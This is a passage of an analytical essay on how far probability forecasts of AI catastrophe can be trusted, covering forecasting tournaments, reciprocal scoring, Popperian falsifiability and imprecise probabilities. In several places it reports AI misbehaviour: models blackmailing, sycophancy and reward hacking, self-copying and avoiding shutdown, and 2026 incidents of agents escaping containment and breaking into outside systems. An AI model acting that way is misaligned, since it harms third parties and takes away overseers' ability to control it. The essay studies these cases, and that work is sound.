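In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use a thought experiment to illustrate this weakness. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster must make about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

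To see why, call G's floor ε, so that ε = 0.01. A fraction ε of events have true probabilities below the floor, and F and G do equally well on the rest. On the events below the floor, F's average advantage is of the order of ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score. Over all events, its average advantage is therefore of the order of ε² or ε³, which is a ten-thousandth or a millionth of a point. The score on a single forecast has a variance of about 0.1, so luck moves the average over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N). For luck to be smaller than F's advantage, N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, which gives the hundred million and the trillion forecasts.

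These are rough orders of magnitude. Including the constants gives about two billion and two trillion, so if anything Narayanan and Kapoor understate their case.

But the result depends heavily on assuming that F and G forecast different events, so that the luck in one record is independent of the luck in the other. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. The same calculation then gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either score. If all the events have true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Catching someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events takes even fewer forecasts, because if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events happened.

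Organisers could detect systematic overestimation of tail risks by asking every forecaster the same few hundred questions about rare events, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that it is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong.

Forecasters' skill is harder to measure on questions about AI catastrophe, because nobody has 300 independent events that resemble one, and people who judge the odds of plane crashes well may not judge this well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, a forecast few people would believe.

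### The tournament of 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the 169 participants included 89 experts on AI or other threats and 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on questions mostly about short-term politics and economics. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and wrote up their reasons in teams. They could win money for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

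These were the median estimates of the risk from AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
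| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about thirty AI experts answered, and the middle half of their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's view. When the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people to work on the same dispute, one camp put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

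The outcome will hardly settle the disagreement either. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters, who said 0.38%, will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and people who said 3% will have given it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.03.

The experts who took part may also be atypical of their fields. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers point out that about 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

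Although the two groups' estimates of the probability differed by a factor of eight, both would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing catastrophes.

### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Institute scored the forecasts on those questions and reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

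Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

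Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend. This is only limited evidence that the forecasters lacked skill, because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The simple rules are also useless for forecasting extinction, because assuming no change gives a probability of zero and there is no trend to extend.

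The mathematics result gives some reason to trust the experts more than the superforecasters about the speed of AI progress, because the experts had given the gold medal nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four AI questions depend on the same surprise, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Forecasters' record on AI benchmarks has little bearing on the dispute about extinction. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants for their forecasts on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement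 is about what AGI would do, which no benchmark result has tested.

The funder also can't settle the matter by picking out the most accurate individuals. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, so good short-range forecasters were about as likely as poor ones to hold each view. Short-run skill may still be relevant to long-run skill, because nobody has a long-run score yet and 38 questions give a noisy measure of ability.

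Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their beliefs when embarrassing feedback is a long way off. They may be right, but someone who sincerely expects a quiet decade followed by a dangerous one would give the same forecasts. So would a sceptic who expects both decades to be quiet, if the scoring were reversed. The pattern shows that the disagreement is about the distant future, but not who caused it.

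AI has again progressed faster than forecasters expected. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May from the Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

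On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, the superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 in nine months, and the experts raised theirs by 0.20. On a demanding definition of AGI, the superforecasters' median date is now 2047 and the experts' is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts. These dates are forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they depend on the panel's own opinion. The Institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report on the panel, after an error involving another question that depended on the panel's opinion.

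### Twenty-five years ahead

Long-range forecasts old enough to check are rare. Luke Muehlhauser looked for some on behalf of Open Philanthropy, and in *How feasible is long-range forecasting* he says he learned little from them. Many were too vague to judge, and few forecasters had said how confident they were.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had a small set of forecasts that avoided both problems. He collected them in 1988 and 1997, and they covered the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, also which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

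On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists clearly beat base rates calculated with hindsight. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092, so expertise made no measurable difference, though both groups beat the base rate. Errors grew with time on both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 all worked in a hurry. They could choose only multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. A forecaster using that scale cannot distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in a million, let alone detect the 1 in 100,000 that S is supposed to achieve. The researchers had also picked subjects on which change was uncommon but not too rare, requiring that between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years.

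They also rescored the forecasts against histories that didn't happen. The proliferation experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb by 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even a 25-year record reflects only the events that happened, and a single rare catastrophe can reverse the ranking.

Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which the strongest sceptics deny, but this is only weak evidence for trusting anyone's forecast of an unprecedented event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are misaligned with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback is slow.

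### Predicting one another

For questions about 2050 or 2100, the tournament's organisers couldn't wait for outcomes, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. Organisers divide proven forecasters into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

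Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with one another can produce honest work under certain assumptions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and expects everyone who does it to reach the same answer, then only 500 million is stable.

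In a randomised experiment using questions with real outcomes, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people under the Brier score, and both groups were more accurate than a control group that received no reward for accuracy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues then had superforecasters estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

That is close to the funder's problem, because S is also a policy whose effect nobody will observe. The forecasters compared the expected outcome without the policy with the expected outcome if the government introduced it immediately and everything else stayed the same. Simply comparing deaths in worlds with and without a mask mandate would be a mistake, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. The funder could ask for the probability of catastrophe with and without S in the same way.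 But if the probability without S were 1%, the probability with S would have to be 0.999%, and few people can claim that much precision.

Reciprocal scoring works badly when forecasters share a bias. Suppose everyone puts a risk at 3% because of the same mistake, and one person notices it and concludes that the true risk is 0.03%. If she can't persuade the other group, she scores better by writing 3%. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. They add that useful discoveries rarely stay private in large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

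The second reply works for facts, such as the contents of an untranslated article, but people can all hear an argument and still not be persuaded by it. The appeal to strong records assumes that skill on ordinary subjects carries over to AI catastrophe, which is the point in question. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the method works only if the easiest way for people to guess what others will say is to work out the truth. The Institute has now published medians of 0.38% and 3%, so participants in any future tournament can more easily base their guesses on those figures.

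In 2022, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk themselves. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though that group included only five experts. Hadshar notes that people who score well on this measure also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, which gives some support to the lower estimates. But the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have scored well because they knew their colleagues' views rather than because they were better at predicting the future.

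### Too high or too low?

If the available scores can't reveal a shared bias, it would help to know its likely direction. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about extinction.

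They also blame the logarithmic score. They argue that an unsure forecaster should choose a figure near the top of the plausible range, because the penalty for saying zero can be infinite. Strictly, the best answer is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 should say about 1 in 200. That can look high to someone who expected a middle figure such as 1 in 1,000, but the mean is the right figure for the funder.

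titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes an experiment that suggests a much larger distortion. When the Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. It then asked members of the same sample to complete "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events such as death by lightning, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million. The wording of the question changed the answer by a factor of 750,000. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be less suggestible, but at the time nobody had tested them in this way.

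titotal adds that people who want to seem humble often retreat to figures that aren't humble at all. An imaginary friend who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will erupt catastrophically within 50 years, so as not to sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Other habits push estimates down. People tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and some avoid information that might frighten them. Multiplying too many steps can also make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as a series of stages and giving Trump about an even chance of surviving each one. This was too low because a candidate strong enough to survive one stage was probably strong enough to survive the next. Groupthink can entrench an error in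 either direction. If a prominent person says 5%, others may settle near that number, but they might have settled near 0.1% if that person had said 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict AI development must justify their figures. This view about what governments owe the public may be a good rule for deciding when to restrict a technology, but it can't show that an estimate is too high.

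### Does stating a number make people accountable?

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities are worth stating even for unique events, because they commit people to a specific claim, while words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Numbers also let readers see how someone's view changes with the evidence. Metaculus forecasters, for example, raised their estimate of the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% in February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Readers can also see who is repeatedly wrong about nearer events. The product manager suggests that someone constantly surprised by AI progress may not be a good judge of whether AI is all hype.

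The reply is right about near events. Because the superforecasters wrote down 2.3%, we can now see how badly they misjudged the mathematics olympiad. The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that 1% and experts 9%. But it is harder to hold forecasters accountable for predictions about more distant events, and almost impossible for extinction by 2100. The Ukraine forecasters, by contrast, had new evidence every week and an answer within months.

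Stated probabilities can be checked for consistency without waiting for any outcome, as the product manager's example unintentionally shows. In it, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which would lead the sceptic to raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of arriving at a risk of one in a thousand implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 today, ten times what the sceptic claims. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had only said "negligible". The sceptic could make the beliefs consistent equally well by raising the present estimate or by planning to react less to the attack.

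## Are predictions of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable, and would that matter?

Consistency checks can expose contradictions in a person's forecasts, but two people can both pass them even if one puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Some critics think neither should give a number. They argue that a figure isn't knowledge if no observation could count against it, and they usually cite the philosopher Karl Popper.

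Popper wanted to know what separates physics from psychoanalysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Einstein's theory of gravity impressed him because it made a risky prediction. It implied that the sun bends starlight by an amount Newton's physics didn't allow, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it. Psychoanalysts, by contrast, could explain opposite actions equally well. If a man pushed a child into the water to drown it, they could cite a repressed desire, and if another man jumped in to save the child, they could say he had sublimated the same desire. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that its supporters must say beforehand which observations those are.

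Popper didn't think unfalsifiable claims were meaningless or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of Copernicus's sun-centred universe, which at first led to no prediction that could have refuted it. Later astronomers worked out how to test it. Popper also let scientists rescue a theory after a failed prediction, as long as the rescue produced new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune in 1846. By contrast, he thought Marxists had blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without making any new predictions.

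Probabilities are hard to falsify. A 10% chance of catastrophe, like the 3% chance of nuclear war, is compatible with either outcome, and even repeated trials can't strictly refute a probability. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, points out that a random sequence will occasionally contain long stretches that deviate from the true proportion by any amount. A fair die can go 100 rolls without a six, although the chance is only about 1 in 80 million. Someone has to decide how improbable a result must be to reject the figure of 1/6, and an event that happens only once provides no sequence to which that threshold could apply. Popper accepted probabilities for single events as physical tendencies of a situation, but objected to treating them as degrees of belief.

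### Numbers for the far future

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, both admirers of Popper, have used his ideas to argue against longtermism, the view that we should think mainly about how our actions affect the far future. They criticize a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which assumes that at least a quadrillion people are still to come and supposes that $1 billion of grants could lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. A gift of $10,000 would then save an expected 100,000 lives, compared with about three if spent on preventing malaria. This is the choice between S and K with a million times more lives at stake.

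Masrani (2020), in *Against longtermism*, starts from the premise that probabilities taken from data differ from invented ones, even if both can go into the same formula. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly contrasts invented probabilities with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday, a calculation anyone could repeat. The contrast is fair, but it is a better reason to give invented figures less weight, which shrinkage already does, than to refuse to compare them with figures taken from data. In *Strong longtermism, irrefutability, and moral progress*, Chugg accepts that malaria estimates and AI estimates differ in degree, and says our scepticism should grow with the size of that difference.

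Masrani also argues that the set of possible futures is infinite and that nobody has a way to measure it, so the probability of a catastrophic future is undefined. He imagines an endless row of alternating white and black balls, half of which seem to be black. If someone rearranges the same balls so that two black ones follow each white one, two-thirds seem to be black. But a die can land in infinitely many ways too, if we count everything a bystander might shout while it rolls, and anyone who wants a 1 should still prefer a six-sided die to a twenty-sided one. We can divide the futures into those with a catastrophe and those without, and give each group a probability without counting the futures inside it. The infinities do cause trouble when there is no limit on how much a future could be worth, as a defender of longtermism concedes in a comment on *A case against strong longtermism*, the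 forum version of Masrani's essay. The stakes of S are capped at a billion lives, so S avoids this problem.

Another premise is that nobody can predict history that depends on knowledge we don't yet have. Someone in the year 1200 couldn't have given a low probability to the invention of the internet, because they couldn't have conceived of it. This is a serious objection to any forecast for the next thousand years. It is weaker against claims about AI in this century, which people can at least state. It also applies equally to the hope that future discoveries will make AI safe.

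The objection I would expect to trouble a funder most concerns the freedom to adjust the figures.

Chugg shows that AI safety still beats malaria prevention if we cut the probability from 0.001% to 0.00001%. (He says it would be more than twice as effective, but the paper's figures make it about 350 times as effective.) If a critic cuts the probability further, an advocate can raise the number of future people. Masrani adds that somebody could invent "super x-risks" with even larger stakes and use them to divert money from AI safety. A calculation doesn't help us choose if its result is the same whatever the evidence. The remedy is to fix the stakes first, then name the probability at which one would change one's mind. For S, that probability is 1 in a million.

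### Does a choice imply a number?

The usual Bayesian reply, which Ramsey and Savage would give, is that the funder still has to spend its budget, and its choice implies a rough probability for S. A commenter on Chugg's essay makes the same point against people who say they know too little to give numbers and then trust their unstated hunches. He writes that it is easy to lie with numbers but even easier to lie without them. Chugg answers that numbers give a false sense of security. He would rather assume that every decision will have unintended bad consequences, and prepare to correct them.

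Masrani's *The Credence Assumption* rejects the premise behind the reply. The Dutch-book argument and similar theorems show that if each belief corresponds to a single number, beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Masrani chooses not to make that assumption. For important decisions, he asks people for advice and looks for flaws in his ideas. He is right that the theorems depend on the assumption, and a choice between two programmes shows only which side of the break-even point the funder is on. But a friend who says that S probably won't work has made a rough judgement of probability. Correcting mistakes as they appear is also a poor plan when one mistake could kill a billion people.

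Popper's philosophy causes its own difficulty for K. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Wesley Salmon asked why, on Popper's account, anyone should use a well-tested theory to make predictions. A theory's test results describe its past performance, and Popper denied that they make it any more likely to be true. A strict Popperian would therefore have trouble explaining why malaria nets that worked last year should work next year, as Masrani and Chugg clearly expect them to.

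Still, some people take the Bayesian reply too far. The philosopher David Thorstad, in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, describes a "nontrivial probability gambit". A critic says that some claim about the long-term future is implausible and lacks evidence, and a longtermist answers that it must have at least some modest chance, such as 1%, which is enough. This doesn't answer the critic, because the probability of an implausible claim with little evidence may be far below 1%. Having to choose forces the funder to judge whether the probability is above or below 1 in a million, but it gives no evidence for either answer.

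### Stories of doom

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes Popper's charge of unfalsifiability against the best-known prediction of AI catastrophe. It responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer, since they run Mechanize, an AI company, and say their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

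Taken literally, the book's title is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because one superintelligent machine coexisting with living people would refute it. In practice, a believer could say that the machine wasn't intelligent enough or hadn't acted yet, and nobody would want to run the experiment. Barnett and colleagues agree that demanding evidence from a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable, and ask instead what the theory implies about the weaker systems that already exist. If it implies nothing about them, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

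In their book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose to kill a person in a staged scenario, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They think these cases fit a theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are human behaviour, so a theory of "human drives" fits better. But people also keep promises and rescue drowning children, so "human drives" can explain almost anything a chatbot does unless someone says which human behaviour to expect and when. Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis.

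Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory would lead one to expect people to catch AI plotting to kill everyone, yet millions use it every day and rarely, if ever, do. If the theory does imply this, it is testable and has done badly. More carefully, they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of either keeping their claims vague or reinterpreting them after the fact. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly words from a system trained to sound friendly are weak evidence about its motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague of poisoning the cookies she brings to the office. Most of us trust the cookies because we know a lot about colleagues, and hardly any of them are poisoners. The two sides disagree partly about how much of that knowledge carries over to AI.

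*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point response, suggests that AI systems may not try to escape unless they know they can. This could rescue the theory in either of Popper's two ways. If the theory's supporters add that systems which can escape, and know it, will try more often, the suggestion yields a new prediction that can be tested, as the hypothesis of Neptune did. Without that addition, it only explains why nothing has happened.

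A reader of the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay objected to counting only empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments surely count for something, but they still need some connection to observation. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried a method from safety engineering on the book's argument. They found that engineers can support a safety claim with direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but that when it is very high, people must instead tie the theoretical arguments to evidence.

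### What each side expected

Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe usually depend on claims that people can check beforehand, even though nobody killed in the catastrophe could confirm the prediction.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI systems will act against their instructions in pursuit of aims nobody intended | Violations become rarer as systems grow more capable and have more opportunities |
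| Developers won't be able to contain advanced systems | Capable systems fail to break out through years of serious testing |
| AI will greatly speed up AI research | Progress stays at its old pace after AI does most of the work |
| Superintelligent AI will kill everyone | A superintelligent AI exists and people survive |

An observation can favour one theory over another only if the two disagree about it. The evidence so far has counted against people who thought AI would remain a narrow tool, and in favour of both Yudkowsky and Soares and Barnett and colleagues, who all expect AI to become very powerful. To test these two camps against each other, we need to know where their predictions differ.

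Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a mature AI's preferences would be practically impossible to predict, so they can make few specific forecasts. They are committed to claiming that unintended aims will appear however developers train a system, and that safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make systems this capable behave in a friendly way.

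Barnett and colleagues said the most plausible risks are already visible in existing systems, such as flattering users and cheating to get a high score (reward hacking). They also expected a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, giving developers time to notice and fix problems. As evidence, they cited how much more controllable OpenAI's models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They didn't say how many failures, or how serious, would make them give up this view.

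In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had acted without authorisation during tests and training. Some had escaped containment and broken into outside organisations' computer systems. The incidents are strong evidence that containment can fail and that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary work, because some of the agents were doing hacking exercises.

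Both camps can find support here. Yudkowsky and Soares would stress that nobody told the agents to attack outsiders. Barnett and colleagues could reply that people detected the attacks while the systems were still too weak to do irreversible harm, and that companies then paused some of their work. The agents' motives also matter, because an agent that breaks out to get a better test score is reward hacking, while one that does so to avoid being shut down is closer to what the book describes. The next few years should be more informative, because the camps disagree about whether fixes will keep working as systems become more capable.

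If incidents like these are twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't, then by Bayes's rule they double the odds of catastrophe. Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 1 to 2, which is 33%. Someone who started at 0.12% should move to 0.24%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 33. The factor of two is invented, and a person who had expected break-ins whether or not a catastrophe was coming might use 1.1. But anyone who counts the incidents as evidence of danger must accept that a year without them would have been evidence of safety.

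### Promises of enormous benefit

Predictions of vast benefits from AI are easier to confirm than predictions of catastrophe, because everyone would be around to see them come true. But they can still be worded in a way that makes them impossible to refute. "AI will one day cure every disease" is like "unicorns exist", which, as Popper noted, no unsuccessful search can disprove. Adding a date makes the prediction testable. The same is true of predictions about steps along the way, such as new drugs passing clinical trials or output per worker rising by a stated amount.

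Masrani's complaint about adjustable figures also applies to the case for faster AI development. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and faster development has a 1% chance of bringing the cure forward by ten years. The expected benefit is 100,000 lives, a hundred times what K saves. If a critic thinks 1% is too high, an advocate can add more diseases or more years. As with shrinkage, critics who dismiss the case for S because someone made up the probability should dismiss this case too, unless its advocates have better evidence.

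### Looking for a test in advance

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to find observations that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 22 participants: eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and eleven "concerned" experts. The concerned experts were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

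They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's annual output below $1 trillion, or its population below a million, for at least a million years. Confirming such a collapse would therefore take at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Writers who quote 25% and 0.1% are using the starting figures. Debate contributed little to even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun giving attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

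The participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would shift their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. The researchers give an example of how much a fairly good one might do. A concerned participant at 25% gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. The average of her two later forecasts, weighted by their chances, is

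0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If someone worried about AI catastrophe considers how she would update on learning whether a particular event, or crux, had happened, the probability-weighted average of her possible later forecasts has to equal her present forecast. If she expected to end up lower on average, she should already be lower. The same is true of a sceptic. If both give the crux the same probability, the expected gap between their forecasts therefore stays the same. A crux can narrow the gap on average only if they also disagree about how likely it is.

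One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The break-ins of 2026 are relevant, but hacking into a company is different from avoiding shutdown.

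Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. Disbelief in the technology doesn't seem to explain it either, because both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, though demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would have made them more worried. The concerned group thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species is often fatal for the others. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the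 loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned group put that chance at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

One sceptic said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy. The funder's arithmetic shows how that could be reasonable. If the catastrophe that S addresses had a 20% chance of happening, S would match K by removing 1/200,000 of the risk. At the sceptics' figure of 0.12%, S would have to remove 1/1,200 of the risk. That is a much larger share, but a funder could accept either probability and still choose S.

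## Should ignorance be stated as a range instead of a number?

The people who debated AI risk in 2023 each had to give a single figure for the chance of catastrophe, and a single figure can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with the question of whether the Earth's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might answer 0.75 but would struggle to explain why they hadn't said 0.7497. It might be more honest to give a range, such as 0.6 to 0.85.

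Imprecise probability, the theory behind such ranges, represents a person's belief by a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability to every event under discussion. The philosopher James Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members all hold exact opinions that fit the evidence but disagree with one another. The lowest probability any member gives an event is its lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. If the lower probability of a catastrophe is 1%, the upper probability of avoiding it is 99%, because the member who gives the first figure also gives the second. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes's rule.

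Members of the funder's committee put the effect of S anywhere from 0 to 1 in 10,000, so they expect it to save anywhere from 0 to 100,000 lives. They all expect K to save 1,000. Some of them therefore favour K and others favour S, and the funder can't decide whom to follow using the theory of belief alone.

A committee's full set of figures contains more information than the lowest and highest alone. If nobody knows anything about a coin, the committee's probabilities for heads range from 0 to 1, and so do its probabilities for tails. But each member's probabilities for heads and tails add up to 1, so all the members agree that if you bet on both sides, exactly one bet will win. Somebody who knew only the two ranges couldn't work that out.

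### Thin evidence

The main argument for ranges is that someone with little evidence shouldn't hold a precise probability. Suppose an observer knows from many tosses that one coin is fair and knows nothing about a second coin. If she has to give a single probability of heads for each, she will probably say 1/2 both times. Joyce says her evidence about the two coins is equally balanced but differs in weight, because she has a lot of it for the first coin and none for the second. On his account, her probability is 1/2 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

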